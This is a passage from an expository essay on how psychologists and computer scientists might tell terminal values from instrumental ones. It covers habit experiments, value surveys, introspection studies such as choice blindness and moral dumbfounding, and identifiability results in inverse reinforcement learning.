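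Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, then told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Of the 107 participants, 66% clearly cut back, and the proportion was higher after three days of training (77%) than after one (56%). In their data and in both earlier datasets, people whose liking for the reward had dropped least also tended to change their behaviour least. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so lingering desire probably explains only some of the apparent habits.

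Anyone testing the honest woman could make the same mistake. If she still reports her errors after her colleague shows her evidence that trust doesn't depend on it, he might conclude that she values honesty for itself or acts from habit, when she didn't believe him.

Another test for habits changes the task so that the action *prevents* the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that this test doesn't reveal the effect of extra training in people either. But *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that, in a game people played on their phones in everyday life, those who trained longer were more likely to keep performing an action after its result lost its value. The most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they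 had practiced more and earned more rewards.

It is also uncertain whether human habits consist of cached values. Gillan and colleagues found that people who rely more on model-based learning are less prone to habits, which fits the theory. The theory also implies that people who rely more on model-free learning should be more prone to habits, but de Wit and colleagues cite two studies that found no such connection. In an exploratory analysis of the phone game, model-free learning was instead associated with goal-directed behaviour.

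The people in these experiments generally kept means and ends apart fairly well. When a snack or a coin lost its value, most groups did less to get it, even after thousands of repetitions. But they had practised for a few days at most, whereas the woman has been telling the truth since childhood.

### When the activity and its goal seem to be one thing

Habits are only one way the distinction might break down. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) propose that an activity seems like its own end when a person no longer separates it from its goal. They call this means-ends fusion. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* explains that the person can't separate the benefits of the activity from doing it, either in thought or in time. According to *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, some earlier psychologists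 looked for particular kinds of activity that motivate people intrinsically. On the fusion theory, intrinsic motivation depends on how an activity is related to its goal, so in principle almost any activity could become its own end.

Kruglanski and colleagues list four conditions that encourage fusion, and the woman's honesty could meet all of them. First, the activity and the goal have often occurred together, as honesty and trust have in her work. Second, the activity is closely tied to that one goal, and she may be honest with clients mainly to earn their trust. Third, the two seem similar, since both involve openness between people. Fourth, the goal follows quickly, as when a client thanks her immediately.

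Fusion doesn't make an activity a terminal value in the sense used here. Someone who dances for fun is intrinsically motivated, because the fun comes with the dancing, but he may value only the fun for its own sake. Similarly, Jordan might value only the inner peace that comes from playing the violin. The theory describes how an activity seems to the person doing it, and the isolation test might give a different result.

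The more troubling idea is that fusion comes in degrees. The rule for the accounts case used one number, *h*, for how much the woman cares about honesty itself and another, *t*, for how much she cares about trust. If the two have fused in her mind, there may be a fact about how much she cares about them together but none about how much she cares about each. Similarly, a couple with a joint bank account may know the total but have no answer to whose money is whose. If they separate, they will have to divide it, and they may have to decide on the shares because there are none to discover. The woman's reaction to the undiscoverable mistake might likewise settle a question that had no answer before. Dewey would have expected this, since he thought deliberation can change what people prize.

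But fusion can't be complete for all values, because people can often tell ends from means. Few commuters, for example, have trouble separating the train journey from the job it takes them to. Psychologists can't work out from the general theory how far the woman's honesty has fused with trust, because that depends on her.

### What the value surveys measure

In the best-known questionnaire about terminal values, published in 1973, the American psychologist Milton Rokeach assumed that they can be separated from instrumental ones. He listed 18 terminal values, such as freedom, happiness and a world at peace, and 18 instrumental values, such as being ambitious, polite or honest. People rank the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives.

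Rokeach used the terms in his own way: terminal values are desirable states of affairs, and instrumental values are desirable ways of behaving. Honesty is therefore an instrumental value for everyone, even a woman who would report a mistake that nobody could discover. Being trusted might count as a terminal value, even for someone who wants trust only because it is good for business.

Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky tested whether people's answers reflect Rokeach's division. In *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values* (1987), they analysed how 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany rated the importance of 36 of Rokeach's values. They used a statistical method to plot the values on a map, with values closer together the more similarly people rated them. In both countries, the terminal and instrumental values occupied different regions of the map. *Toward a Theory of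 the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990) extended the work to other places, including Hong Kong, and reported the same division in every sample.

In *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), Schwartz used evidence from 20 countries to describe two basic dimensions that organise people's values. One contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other contrasts self-interest with concern for others. Both dimensions describe what people want, regardless of whether they want it as an end or as a means.

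The separate regions on the earlier maps show that people tend to rate states of affairs differently from ways of behaving. The wording may have contributed to this difference, because Rokeach phrased most of his terminal values as nouns and his instrumental ones as adjectives. A more basic limitation is that people rated how important each value was, not why it mattered to them, so the woman who cares only about honesty and the woman who cares only about trust could both give honesty the highest rating.

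### Telling a new end from stored worth

When someone keeps doing something that has lost its original purpose, the activity may have become an end, or it may just have a stored value that hasn't faded yet. Greenberg's value trap could be either. Devaluation experiments can't distinguish the two because they last only a few minutes after the result loses its value.

A longer experiment could. Suppose volunteers use an app every day to send figures to a partner, and the app pays them a small bonus whenever they press a button to correct one of their own errors. After several months the researcher stops the bonus and proves to them that their partners never see the corrections. From then on, correcting an error takes a little effort and brings nothing. The researcher then watches what they do over the following months. For some of the volunteers, she also changes the app, so that the usual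 button sends a false figure and the only way to send a true one is a slow form that nobody has used before. The theories predict different results:

| Change | Correcting is only a means | Correcting has stored worth | Correcting has become an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bonus stops | Stops at once | Continues | Continues |
| Months pass without a bonus | Doesn't start again | Gradually stops | Continues |
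| Only the new form sends true figures | Uses neither | Tends to press the old button | Switches to the form |

The change to the app is the most informative, because filling in the form has never been rewarded. Someone who fills it in probably wants the figures to be accurate, and isn't just repeating an action that used to be rewarded. The old button is less informative, since people are good at stopping a habit when they can see it does harm. A volunteer who uses neither may only have had a habit of pressing the button.

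The slow decline is harder to interpret, because people also tire of things they once loved for their own sake. Comparing volunteers who had many errors to correct with others who had few would help. A stored worth should fade with the number of unrewarded corrections, whereas boredom may depend more on how much time has passed. The researcher could also ask some volunteers to spend a few minutes a day vividly imagining that nothing follows from a correction, an exercise that resembles Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy. If imagined experience works like real experience, the worth might fade sooner. Before they start, she should ask whether they would be sorry to stop caring, since most people are happy to lose a mere habit.

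The woman can't infer much from the fact that her reluctance to lie has outlasted her childhood unease about leaving food on her plate. A stored value changes only when a person acts and experiences the result. She has left food on her plate hundreds of times without being punished. But she hardly ever lies, so her aversion to lying has had few chances to change since her parents stopped punishing her. If the aversion is purely stored, it could last for the rest of her life.

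## Can people tell which of their values are basic?

Nearly every method of finding terminal values relies at some point on what people say about themselves. When the woman who reported her mistake thinks about why she did it, she could go wrong in three ways, and psychologists have found signs of each. She might overlook a value, such as fairness to clients. She might notice a value but misreport its basis, saying that she is honest for the sake of trust when she would be honest anyway. Or she might have no settled answer, so what she says depends on how someone asks.

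### Giving the wrong reason for a choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a fake consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned the stockings' position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have made a difference.

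Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, rather than by observing their own minds. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a harrowing passage from a novel, some without its description of a baby's messy crib. The description didn't measurably change the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the effects that the readers reported, so the reports didn't show any knowledge that an outsider lacked.

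People can even mistake the effect of a feeling for its cause. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent, and who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said that this had made them like him less. But these features were essentially the same in both versions, so the students' dislike of him must have caused the irritation. Similarly, the woman's hatred of lying might lead her to believe that lies destroy trust, and she might then give the loss of trust as her reason for hating lying.

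Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also expect people to report the cause of a response accurately when that cause is noticeable and plausible. This helps the woman only a little, because a concern for trust and a concern for honesty itself are both plausible reasons for what she did.

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the studies behind their argument used unsuitable statistics. A reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows's related experiment found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons.

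It is also hard to tell from a comparison of groups which individuals are wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Hardly anyone mentioned the pairs when explaining an answer, and some students said they liked the Tide box. But about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it without the pairs, so some of these explanations may have been correct.

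The stocking study shows even less about values. The stockings' position on the table influenced people's choices, but nobody values where a pair sits on a table. A shopper who wrongly says she chose a pair for its knit may still be right that she wants well-made stockings.

### Defending the opposite view

Experiments on moral opinions are closer to the woman's question. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles, and the other half rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

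The questionnaire was rigged to change some of the statements after participants had responded to them. When they turned the first page over, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering reversed versions of those statements. A man who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to. The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

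People accepted just over half of the reversed answers, even though the researchers counted an answer as corrected if the person claimed afterwards to have felt something was wrong. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged the explanations, and by their unanimous verdict 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals. Even when the original answer was at the end of the scale, people missed nearly a third of the reversals.

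Psychologists call this choice blindness. They first demonstrated it by asking people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then handing them the photograph they had not chosen. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to notice 87% of these switches at the time.

Some participants may have noticed a reversal and been too embarrassed to say so. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling people that they could take their time and that nobody would judge their opinions. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that the effect persists when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* suggests that people may still register a switch without being aware of it. Participants might also trust the page more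 than their memory, and assume that they must have had a reason for the answer in front of them.

Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that opinions people can reverse so easily are not real opinions, because that would imply that half of the Swedish population had no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They suggest that people may be flexible about complicated questions. Several of the statements also involve a conflict between values, such as privacy and public safety, so someone who cares about both can sincerely argue for either side. As with the preference reversals in Las Vegas, people may be sure that they hold two values but unsure how to balance them.

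The experiment does show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of what led to an answer. Many participants explained views they had never expressed, so the reasons they gave can't have led to their original answers. The woman's ready answer to her colleague about trust is suspect for the same reason.

A researcher could use the trick to study terminal values directly. She could ask people to mark whether they value honesty mainly for itself or mainly for the trust it brings, reverse some of their answers, and then ask them to explain each one. If most people explained the reversed answers as readily as their real ones, they would probably have no settled view about why they value honesty, although they might value it as firmly as anyone.

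### Why people say they punish, and what moves their sentences

People can value punishment, like honesty, as a means or as an end. Those who believe in deterrence want to punish criminals to prevent future crimes, while those who believe in just deserts think wrongdoers should suffer in proportion to what they did, whether or not any good comes of it.

Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, compared people's stated aims with the features of a crime that influenced the sentences they gave. People who want to deter crime should give longer sentences for crimes that are hard to detect, because criminals who are unlikely to be caught need a greater threat to deter them. They should also give longer sentences when the sentence will be widely publicized. People who want to give criminals what they deserve should base the sentence on the crime's seriousness and motive.

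In the first experiment, 336 Princeton students each read about one crime and rated how severe the punishment should be, from 1 to 7. The crime was more or less deserving of punishment, for example dumping toxic waste for profit or embezzling from an employer. It also gave more or less reason for deterrence, because it was hard or easy to detect or would receive a lot of publicity or little. These were the average ratings:

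| Reason for deterrence | Less deserving | More deserving |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| Stronger | 4.17 | 5.46 |

The more deserving crimes raised the ratings by more than a point. On a separate scale of prison terms, they raised the sentence from several months to just over a year. The need for deterrence made almost no difference.

In the third experiment, which also measured people's aims, 351 students read about an embezzler who sent the money either to underpaid factory workers overseas or to a personal gambling account. The students rated their support for just deserts at 5.4 out of 7 and for deterrence at 4.7. They also wanted the company to spend more on preventing such crimes than on catching the culprit. But the sentences they gave again depended on the embezzler's motive, not on how hard the crime was to detect. They also wanted to spend more on prevention when the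 money went to gambling, but not when the crime was harder to detect.

Carlsmith and colleagues say in their abstract that the students strongly preferred deterrence. The students' answers about spending fit that claim, but when they rated the two philosophies directly, they slightly preferred just deserts. So most of them recognised the aim that seems to have determined the sentences they gave. If they made a mistake, it was to think that deterrence mattered nearly as much.

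Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, reports two further studies with nationally representative samples. In one, 133 people gave sentences that followed just deserts, but their stated reasons were unrelated to how closely their sentences did so. In the other, 125 people tended to rate laws based on deterrence as fair in the abstract, then often rejected the results when they saw the laws applied. One school policy in the study, for example, required immediate expulsion for any drug offence, regardless of the drug or the amount.

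Students' indifference to the chance of detection is weak evidence about their aims, because people may want to deter crime but not know how. In a check Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson ran beforehand, 68% of another 117 students classed the chance of detection as relevant to deterrence after reading short descriptions of both philosophies. But it is easier to recognise a connection than to use it, and when students in the second experiment tried to sentence as a believer in deterrence would, they mostly seemed to think that deterrence just meant more punishment. The effect of the embezzler's motive is better evidence, because someone who cares only about deterrence has no obvious reason to punish an embezzler less for having a kind motive.

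People may also care about deterrence when they think about laws, and about just deserts when they sentence a particular person. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. If they are right, people who say they support both aims are describing themselves accurately, but a researcher who watches them sentence one offender at a time will see only their concern for just deserts. Similarly, someone who approves of a strict school policy and then objects to expelling a particular pupil may have learned something about the policy. Rawls would expect her to revise her principle, and doing so need not mean that she was ignorant of her own motives.

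A value can also have no visible effect until another one stops applying. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), the same three researchers found that people gave harsher sentences for more serious offences, but not for offenders who were more likely to reoffend. Preventing further harm did influence the sentence in one case, which involved a brain tumour. Someone who had seen only the ordinary cases might have concluded that these people didn't care about prevention at all.

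The most direct test is to remove the reason a person gives for a value and see whether they still hold it. Carlsmith and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Ellsworth and Ross, which found that people who supported the death penalty as a deterrent did not change their minds when given evidence that it doesn't deter. If they believed this evidence, deterrence can't have been their only reason, but they may have doubted the evidence.

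### Taking away the harm

In a 2000 study of 31 University of Virginia students, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy tried to remove people's reasons for objecting to incest by telling them a story. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) describes the study. In the story, a brother and sister at college decide to have sex once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

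Only 20% of the students thought this was acceptable. An interviewer then challenged the others' reasons, pointing out that nobody had been harmed, but the share who found it acceptable rose only to 32%. Haidt says many people eventually reply with something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." He calls this moral dumbfounding. He thinks a flash of revulsion produces the judgment and people look for reasons afterwards.

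Royzman and colleagues suspected that people didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The students gave an average of 83 to the claim that the pair would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer, and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

In a second study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved of what the pair did. After hearing that no harm had occurred or would occur, none of the 21 changed their judgment, but the average number of reasons they gave fell from about two to 0.28. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. All 21 still believed that the pair's actions would have bad consequences, even though their responses look like dumbfounding.

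The interviewers asked 17 of the students about this inconsistency, and all agreed they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had assumed they had to answer as if no harm was possible. They apparently knew of a reason but thought the conversation didn't allow them to give it. An interviewer who keeps telling the woman that trust is not at stake could likewise get her to stop mentioning trust without changing what she believes.

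In their third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove. Of 53 students, 14 believed that the pair had come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Only four of these 14 had condemned the pair. In interviews, one of the four changed her judgment, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third said he had meant only that society disapproves. The fourth saw the inconsistency and kept both views. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53.

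The study can't show that dumbfounding is as rare as this figure suggests. Most of the 53 students couldn't have met the definition, because they either believed there was harm or thought harm wasn't necessary for an act to be wrong. Of the three who really disapproved and had no supporting reason, one was dumbfounded, but three people are too few to estimate a rate. The study does show that Haidt's interview can't distinguish people who have no reasons from people who have stopped giving them.

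People might also believe an act is harmful because they already judge it wrong. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge research by Gray and others suggesting that people quickly infer harm wherever they see a wrong. They reply that such beliefs are still sincere and give people a reason to disapprove. That is a fair defence of people's rationality. But if a student expects the pair to suffer only because he already condemns them, the expected suffering isn't the source of his condemnation, even if he sincerely says it is.

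According to the online notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Björklund reported in 2008 that giving people an extra mental task increased dumbfounding without changing their judgments. The notes cite further evidence of this effect from McHugh, McGann, Igou and Kinsella (2023). Haidt would expect this result if people judge first and search for reasons later. But people who have good reasons would also find it harder to put them into words while doing something else.

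We would expect someone who values something for its own sake to have no further reason for valuing it, but Haidt treats the lack of one as a defect in the person's thinking. Suppose the woman says that concealing even a mistake nobody could discover would just be wrong, and can give no further reason. She may be correctly reporting a terminal value or reporting a flash of disgust, and we can't tell which from her answer.

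Some of the students in the third study did say that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when nobody is harmed. When Royzman and colleagues asked them for a further reason, 70.8% mentioned more general bad consequences. The researchers conclude that few people may be committed to moral rules for their own sake. But asking for a further reason implies that there ought to be one, and a cooperative student will usually supply it. The woman's remark about trust could be an answer of this kind. She might think that people need honesty to trust one another, even if that is not why she is honest.

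### Forgetting to mention a value

None of these experiments shows how many values people overlook. Bond, Carlson and Keeney studied this in 2008 by asking people to list their objectives for a decision and then showing them a longer list. People recognised objectives on the longer list as important to them, although they had left them out of their own. (Keeney is the decision analyst who sorts objectives into means and fundamental ones.)

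Such an omission can distort a why-chain. If the woman forgets that she cares about fairness, she may trace her honesty back to trust only because she can't think of anything else. Greenberg may have overlooked some of his own values in this way, though partly because of a theory.

Recognising a value on a list is weaker evidence that someone holds it than thinking of it unaided. Carlsmith and colleagues note that people who are shown several justifications for punishment tend to agree with all of them, because they all sound good. Someone may tick an objective that she has but had forgotten, or one that she is embarrassed to say she doesn't have. Including some attractive objectives that have nothing to do with the decision would help, because if she ticks these too, her other ticks are weaker evidence of what she values.

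### What prompts, time and repetition can do

Prompts help most with overlooked values, because a person can often recognise what she failed to recall. They are less reliable for finding out why she values it. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to get hold of two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. When questioned persistently, slightly less than a third of them said that his hint had helped. But when Maier had also given people a useless hint, by twirling a weight on a cord, they all credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

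The experiments with an extra mental task suggest that more time should help someone who has reasons but can't put them into words. It may also help her notice that two of her answers conflict. But it won't necessarily correct a mistaken reason, since she can spend the time thinking of better arguments for it. Some psychologists trust what people say while they are deciding more than what they say afterwards. For example, the woman could have written down what she was thinking before she reported her mistake and her colleague asked her to defend it.

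Repeated testing is the best way to discover that someone has no settled answer. If the woman says in March that she values honesty for its own sake, and in June that she values it for the sake of trust, at least one of her answers is unreliable. Repeated testing may also settle the question for her, as repeated trading did for the people who stopped reversing their preferences. In that case, her consistency wouldn't show whether she had an answer before. Repeated testing also can't reveal a mistake that she makes every time. Nisbett and Wilson would expect her to be consistent if she always relied on the same theory about why people are honest.

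Researchers can use imagined cases, such as those in the experience-machine studies, to avoid asking people for their reasons, but people's answers are still only predictions. The students whose version of the novel left out the crib wrongly predicted how reading its description would have affected them.

To show that introspection works, a study would have to find that people's answers predict their own behaviour better than other people's guesses do. Suppose a researcher asks 200 accountants whether they would still be honest if honesty made no difference to trust, and asks a colleague of each to guess whether they would. Some months later, each accountant gets a chance to correct an error that they are sure nobody else will discover. If the accountants' answers predict who corrects it better than the colleagues' guesses do, the accountants knew something about themselves that others couldn't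 easily see. If the guesses are just as good, the accountants may have been relying on the same general theories about people as everyone else. The researcher should also question some accountants only after the test, in case those asked beforehand correct the error just to live up to what they said.

The punishment experiments contain a weak version of this test. In the first, students who favoured deterrence over just deserts responded a little more to the need for deterrence than students with the opposite view. The difference accounted for about 2% of the variation in their ratings and narrowly missed statistical significance. A similar difference in the third experiment was not significant either. Carlsmith and colleagues measured each student's view with only two questions, which may have hidden a stronger connection. The students may have known something about their own aims, but the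 experiments didn't test whether an observer could have guessed those aims just as well.

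## Can choices show why something is valued?

Because people can be wrong about their own reasons, a researcher might prefer to ignore their explanations and give them the right choices to make. For the woman with the accounts, these would be choices in which concealment doesn't threaten trust. Computer scientists have studied how much an observer can learn this way. They call the task of working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. While economists can use Afriat's theorem to check whether any ranking fits a person's purchases, computer scientists ask whether even unlimited observation of behaviour could single out one set of rewards, a question they call identifiability.

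### Moving a reward to an earlier step

In these models, an agent moves from one situation to another and gets a reward, which may be zero or negative, at each step. Later rewards count for less. If the discount factor, γ, is 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 of its size when it comes one step later and 0.81 when two steps later. The best behaviour has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

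Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can change the rewards in a certain way without changing the best behaviour. Give each situation *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential. Then, for every step from a situation *s* to a situation *s*′, add this to the reward:

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Programmers use the method to guide a program towards a goal while it learns. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) describes what can go wrong without the method. Two researchers rewarded a program for steering a bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for steering away, and it rode in circles. If they had used potentials, the program would have lost as much by riding away as it gained by riding back.

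The same method can make an agent look as if it values a means for its own sake. Suppose two agents, A and B, can win someone's trust and then go on to friendship, which ends the story. A gets a reward of 1 for reaching friendship and nothing for anything else. B gets the same rewards plus the adjustments produced by a Φ of 1 at trust and 0 everywhere else. Gaining trust adds (0.9 × 1) − 0 = 0.9, and going on to friendship adds (0.9 × 0) − 1 = −1, which cancels the reward for friendship. Each step spent waiting at trust adds (0.9 × 1) − 1 = −0.1.

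| Step | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gain trust | 0 | 0.9 |
| Go from trust to friendship | 1 | 0 |
| Spend another step at trust | 0 | −0.1 |

If they go straight through trust to friendship, their totals are:

A: 0 + (0.9 × 1) = 0.9

B: 0.9 + (0.9 × 0) = 0.9

If they gain trust and stay there for ever, their totals are:

A: 0

B: 0.9 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.9 − (0.1 × 9) = 0

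Both agents therefore prefer to go on to friendship by the same margin. The margin is the same because B gains a situation's potential on arriving there, then loses it by waiting there or leaving. Only the starting point's potential remains, and it is the same for every route.

### Does B value trust for its own sake?

Trust that never leads to friendship is worth nothing to B overall. B seems to value trust for its own sake because it gets its whole reward for gaining trust and none for reaching friendship. But the 0.9 it gets for trust is like an advance on a salary, which an employee has to pay back if she never does the work.

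A and B have the same terminal values by the standard of Yudkowsky's penicillin model, because any complete course of events gives both the same total reward. They differ only in when they receive it. This seems right if rewards are just numbers that describe choices. But if rewards are feelings, B would be delighted to win someone's trust, slightly uneasy for as long as nothing came of it, and unmoved by the friendship itself. A and B would then differ in a way that matters to them but that nobody could detect from their choices.

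An agent that values trust for itself in the ordinary sense would act differently. Suppose C gets 0.2 for every step it spends at trust and nothing for friendship. Staying at trust forever is worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 to C, and going on to friendship is worth nothing, so C stays. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse of their theorem. Unless one assumes more about the environment, any change to the rewards can alter the best behaviour, except adding potentials and multiplying all the rewards by a positive number. There are therefore circumstances in which C's attachment to trust would show in its choices, as it does here.

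Watching A and B learn would not distinguish them either. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners. One receives the extra rewards. The other receives only the original rewards but starts with higher expectations of situations that have a high potential. If they have the same experiences, they revise their estimates by the same amounts, and they are then equally likely to take any given action next if they choose by comparing how good the available actions seem. So a learner who is rewarded for trust itself can act exactly like one who only starts out expecting trust to lead to good things, even though the first seems to value trust as an end and the second seems to believe it is a means.

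*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies evidence that would separate A from B. Suppose each agent compares short stretches of events and ignores whatever comes afterwards. A stretch that ends with gaining trust is worth 0.9 to B but 0 to A, the same as a stretch in which nothing happens. With unlimited comparisons like this, and judgments noisy in exactly the way Skalse and colleagues assume, a researcher could work out the reward for every possible step.

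This is much like the isolation test. But nobody can choose to win a friend's trust and have nothing happen afterwards. A person can only say which stretch of events seems better, so the researcher would again have to rely on what people say.

### What a change of circumstances can reveal

The woman with the accounts presents a different problem, because an observer may not know which result of her action she cares about. Suppose half of her clients thank her when she reports a mistake. If she cares about honesty, every report might be worth 4 to her. If she cares about thanks, a report might be worth 8 when the client thanks her and 0 when he doesn't. A report is worth 4 on average either way, so she would behave the same way. But if she moved to a firm whose clients never thank anyone, a report would still be worth 4 to her if she cared about honesty, and nothing if she cared about thanks.

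Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can make predictions unreliable. If rewards may depend on what follows an action, a set of rewards can fit everything an agent does in one environment but imply almost any behavior in another where actions have different chances of leading to each result. An economist who has watched the woman only at the first firm therefore has no basis for predicting what she will do at the second.

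*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much more an observer can learn by watching the same agent in a second environment. In the paper's model, the agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes chooses a worse one. Its behaviour in a single environment is consistent with many different sets of rewards. If there are three situations with two actions in each, for example, there are six unknown rewards, but behaviour provides only three numbers, the probabilities of choosing the first action in each situation.

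If the researcher can watch the agent in two environments that differ enough, or with two different discount factors, they can work out all of its rewards up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice. This requires the agent's rewards to be the same both times, so it wouldn't help with a woman who came to care more about honesty because of her move.

Changing the environment still can't separate A from B. Cao and colleagues attach each reward to an action in a situation, regardless of where the action leads. B's rewards depend on where each step leads, so the theorem about potentials applies to them in every environment. Changing the agents' patience does separate them. Suppose the discount factor falls to 0.5 for both, their rewards stay the same, and they can take an immediate prize of 0.7 instead of seeking trust. The route through trust to friendship is now worth only 0.5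 to A, who takes the prize, but still 0.9 to B, who seeks trust. B would refuse the prize even if trust could never lead to friendship, because staying at trust for ever is now worth 0.8, so an impatient B does seem to value trust for itself.

This would be hard to try on a person, because someone who becomes less patient, perhaps after learning she is seriously ill, may also change her mind about what matters. These results also assume that each additional unit of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that earlier work on identifiability shares this assumption, although some researchers model people's discounting differently.

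A researcher who can choose the environments may not need many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a method for an observer who can put an agent in any environment. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. Some environments reveal more than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that contain the same features in different layouts. Rewards learned in the first layout may fail in the second, but rewards learned in the second work in both. Likewise, a single month in which being honest and being trusted require different choices could reveal more about the woman than twenty years in which the same choices achieve both.

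Other recent work confirms the limits on what one environment can reveal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about potentials to models with a continuous range of situations and actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that economists who study sequences of choices use the same model as computer scientists under a different name. One way the economists get a unique answer is to assume that they already know the reward for one "anchor" action in each situation, but this adds information that the choices don't provide. The observer may also be uncertain about the agent's beliefs, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) emphasises, and so may have to guess whether the woman expected an auditor.

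### When the person may be making mistakes

The results so far assume that the researcher knows how an agent gets from its rewards to its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

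One might hope to pick out the right explanation by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. They find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Applied to the woman, these would be:

- She wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
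- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always fails.

Even a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour can be reversed into an absurd one that fits equally well and takes hardly any more words. An observer could say that the woman wants to be honest and is fairly good at getting what she wants. The observer could also reverse both parts, and say that she wants to deceive people but plans as if she wanted the opposite.

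Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is and why, for example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. Their results also require a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language that makes any chosen explanation short.

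Observing the woman in more environments may not solve this problem. Even if she reports a mistake that nobody could have discovered, someone can still claim that she wanted the bonus and chose badly. Her own account doesn't settle it either, because speaking is also behaviour, and a strange enough planner could make her say "I wanted to be honest" no matter what she wanted.

People don't take such explanations seriously in daily life. They constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Economists also need such assumptions when they correct for mistakes in people's choices to find underlying preferences, which is one reason economists disagree about the results.

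An observer can reasonably assume that the woman doesn't always do the opposite of what she wants. To separate her ends from her means, the observer also has to assume that she would give up a means once she learned that it no longer worked. That is less certain, because her honesty may be a cached value that she would keep anyway.

### What people give up to keep a decision

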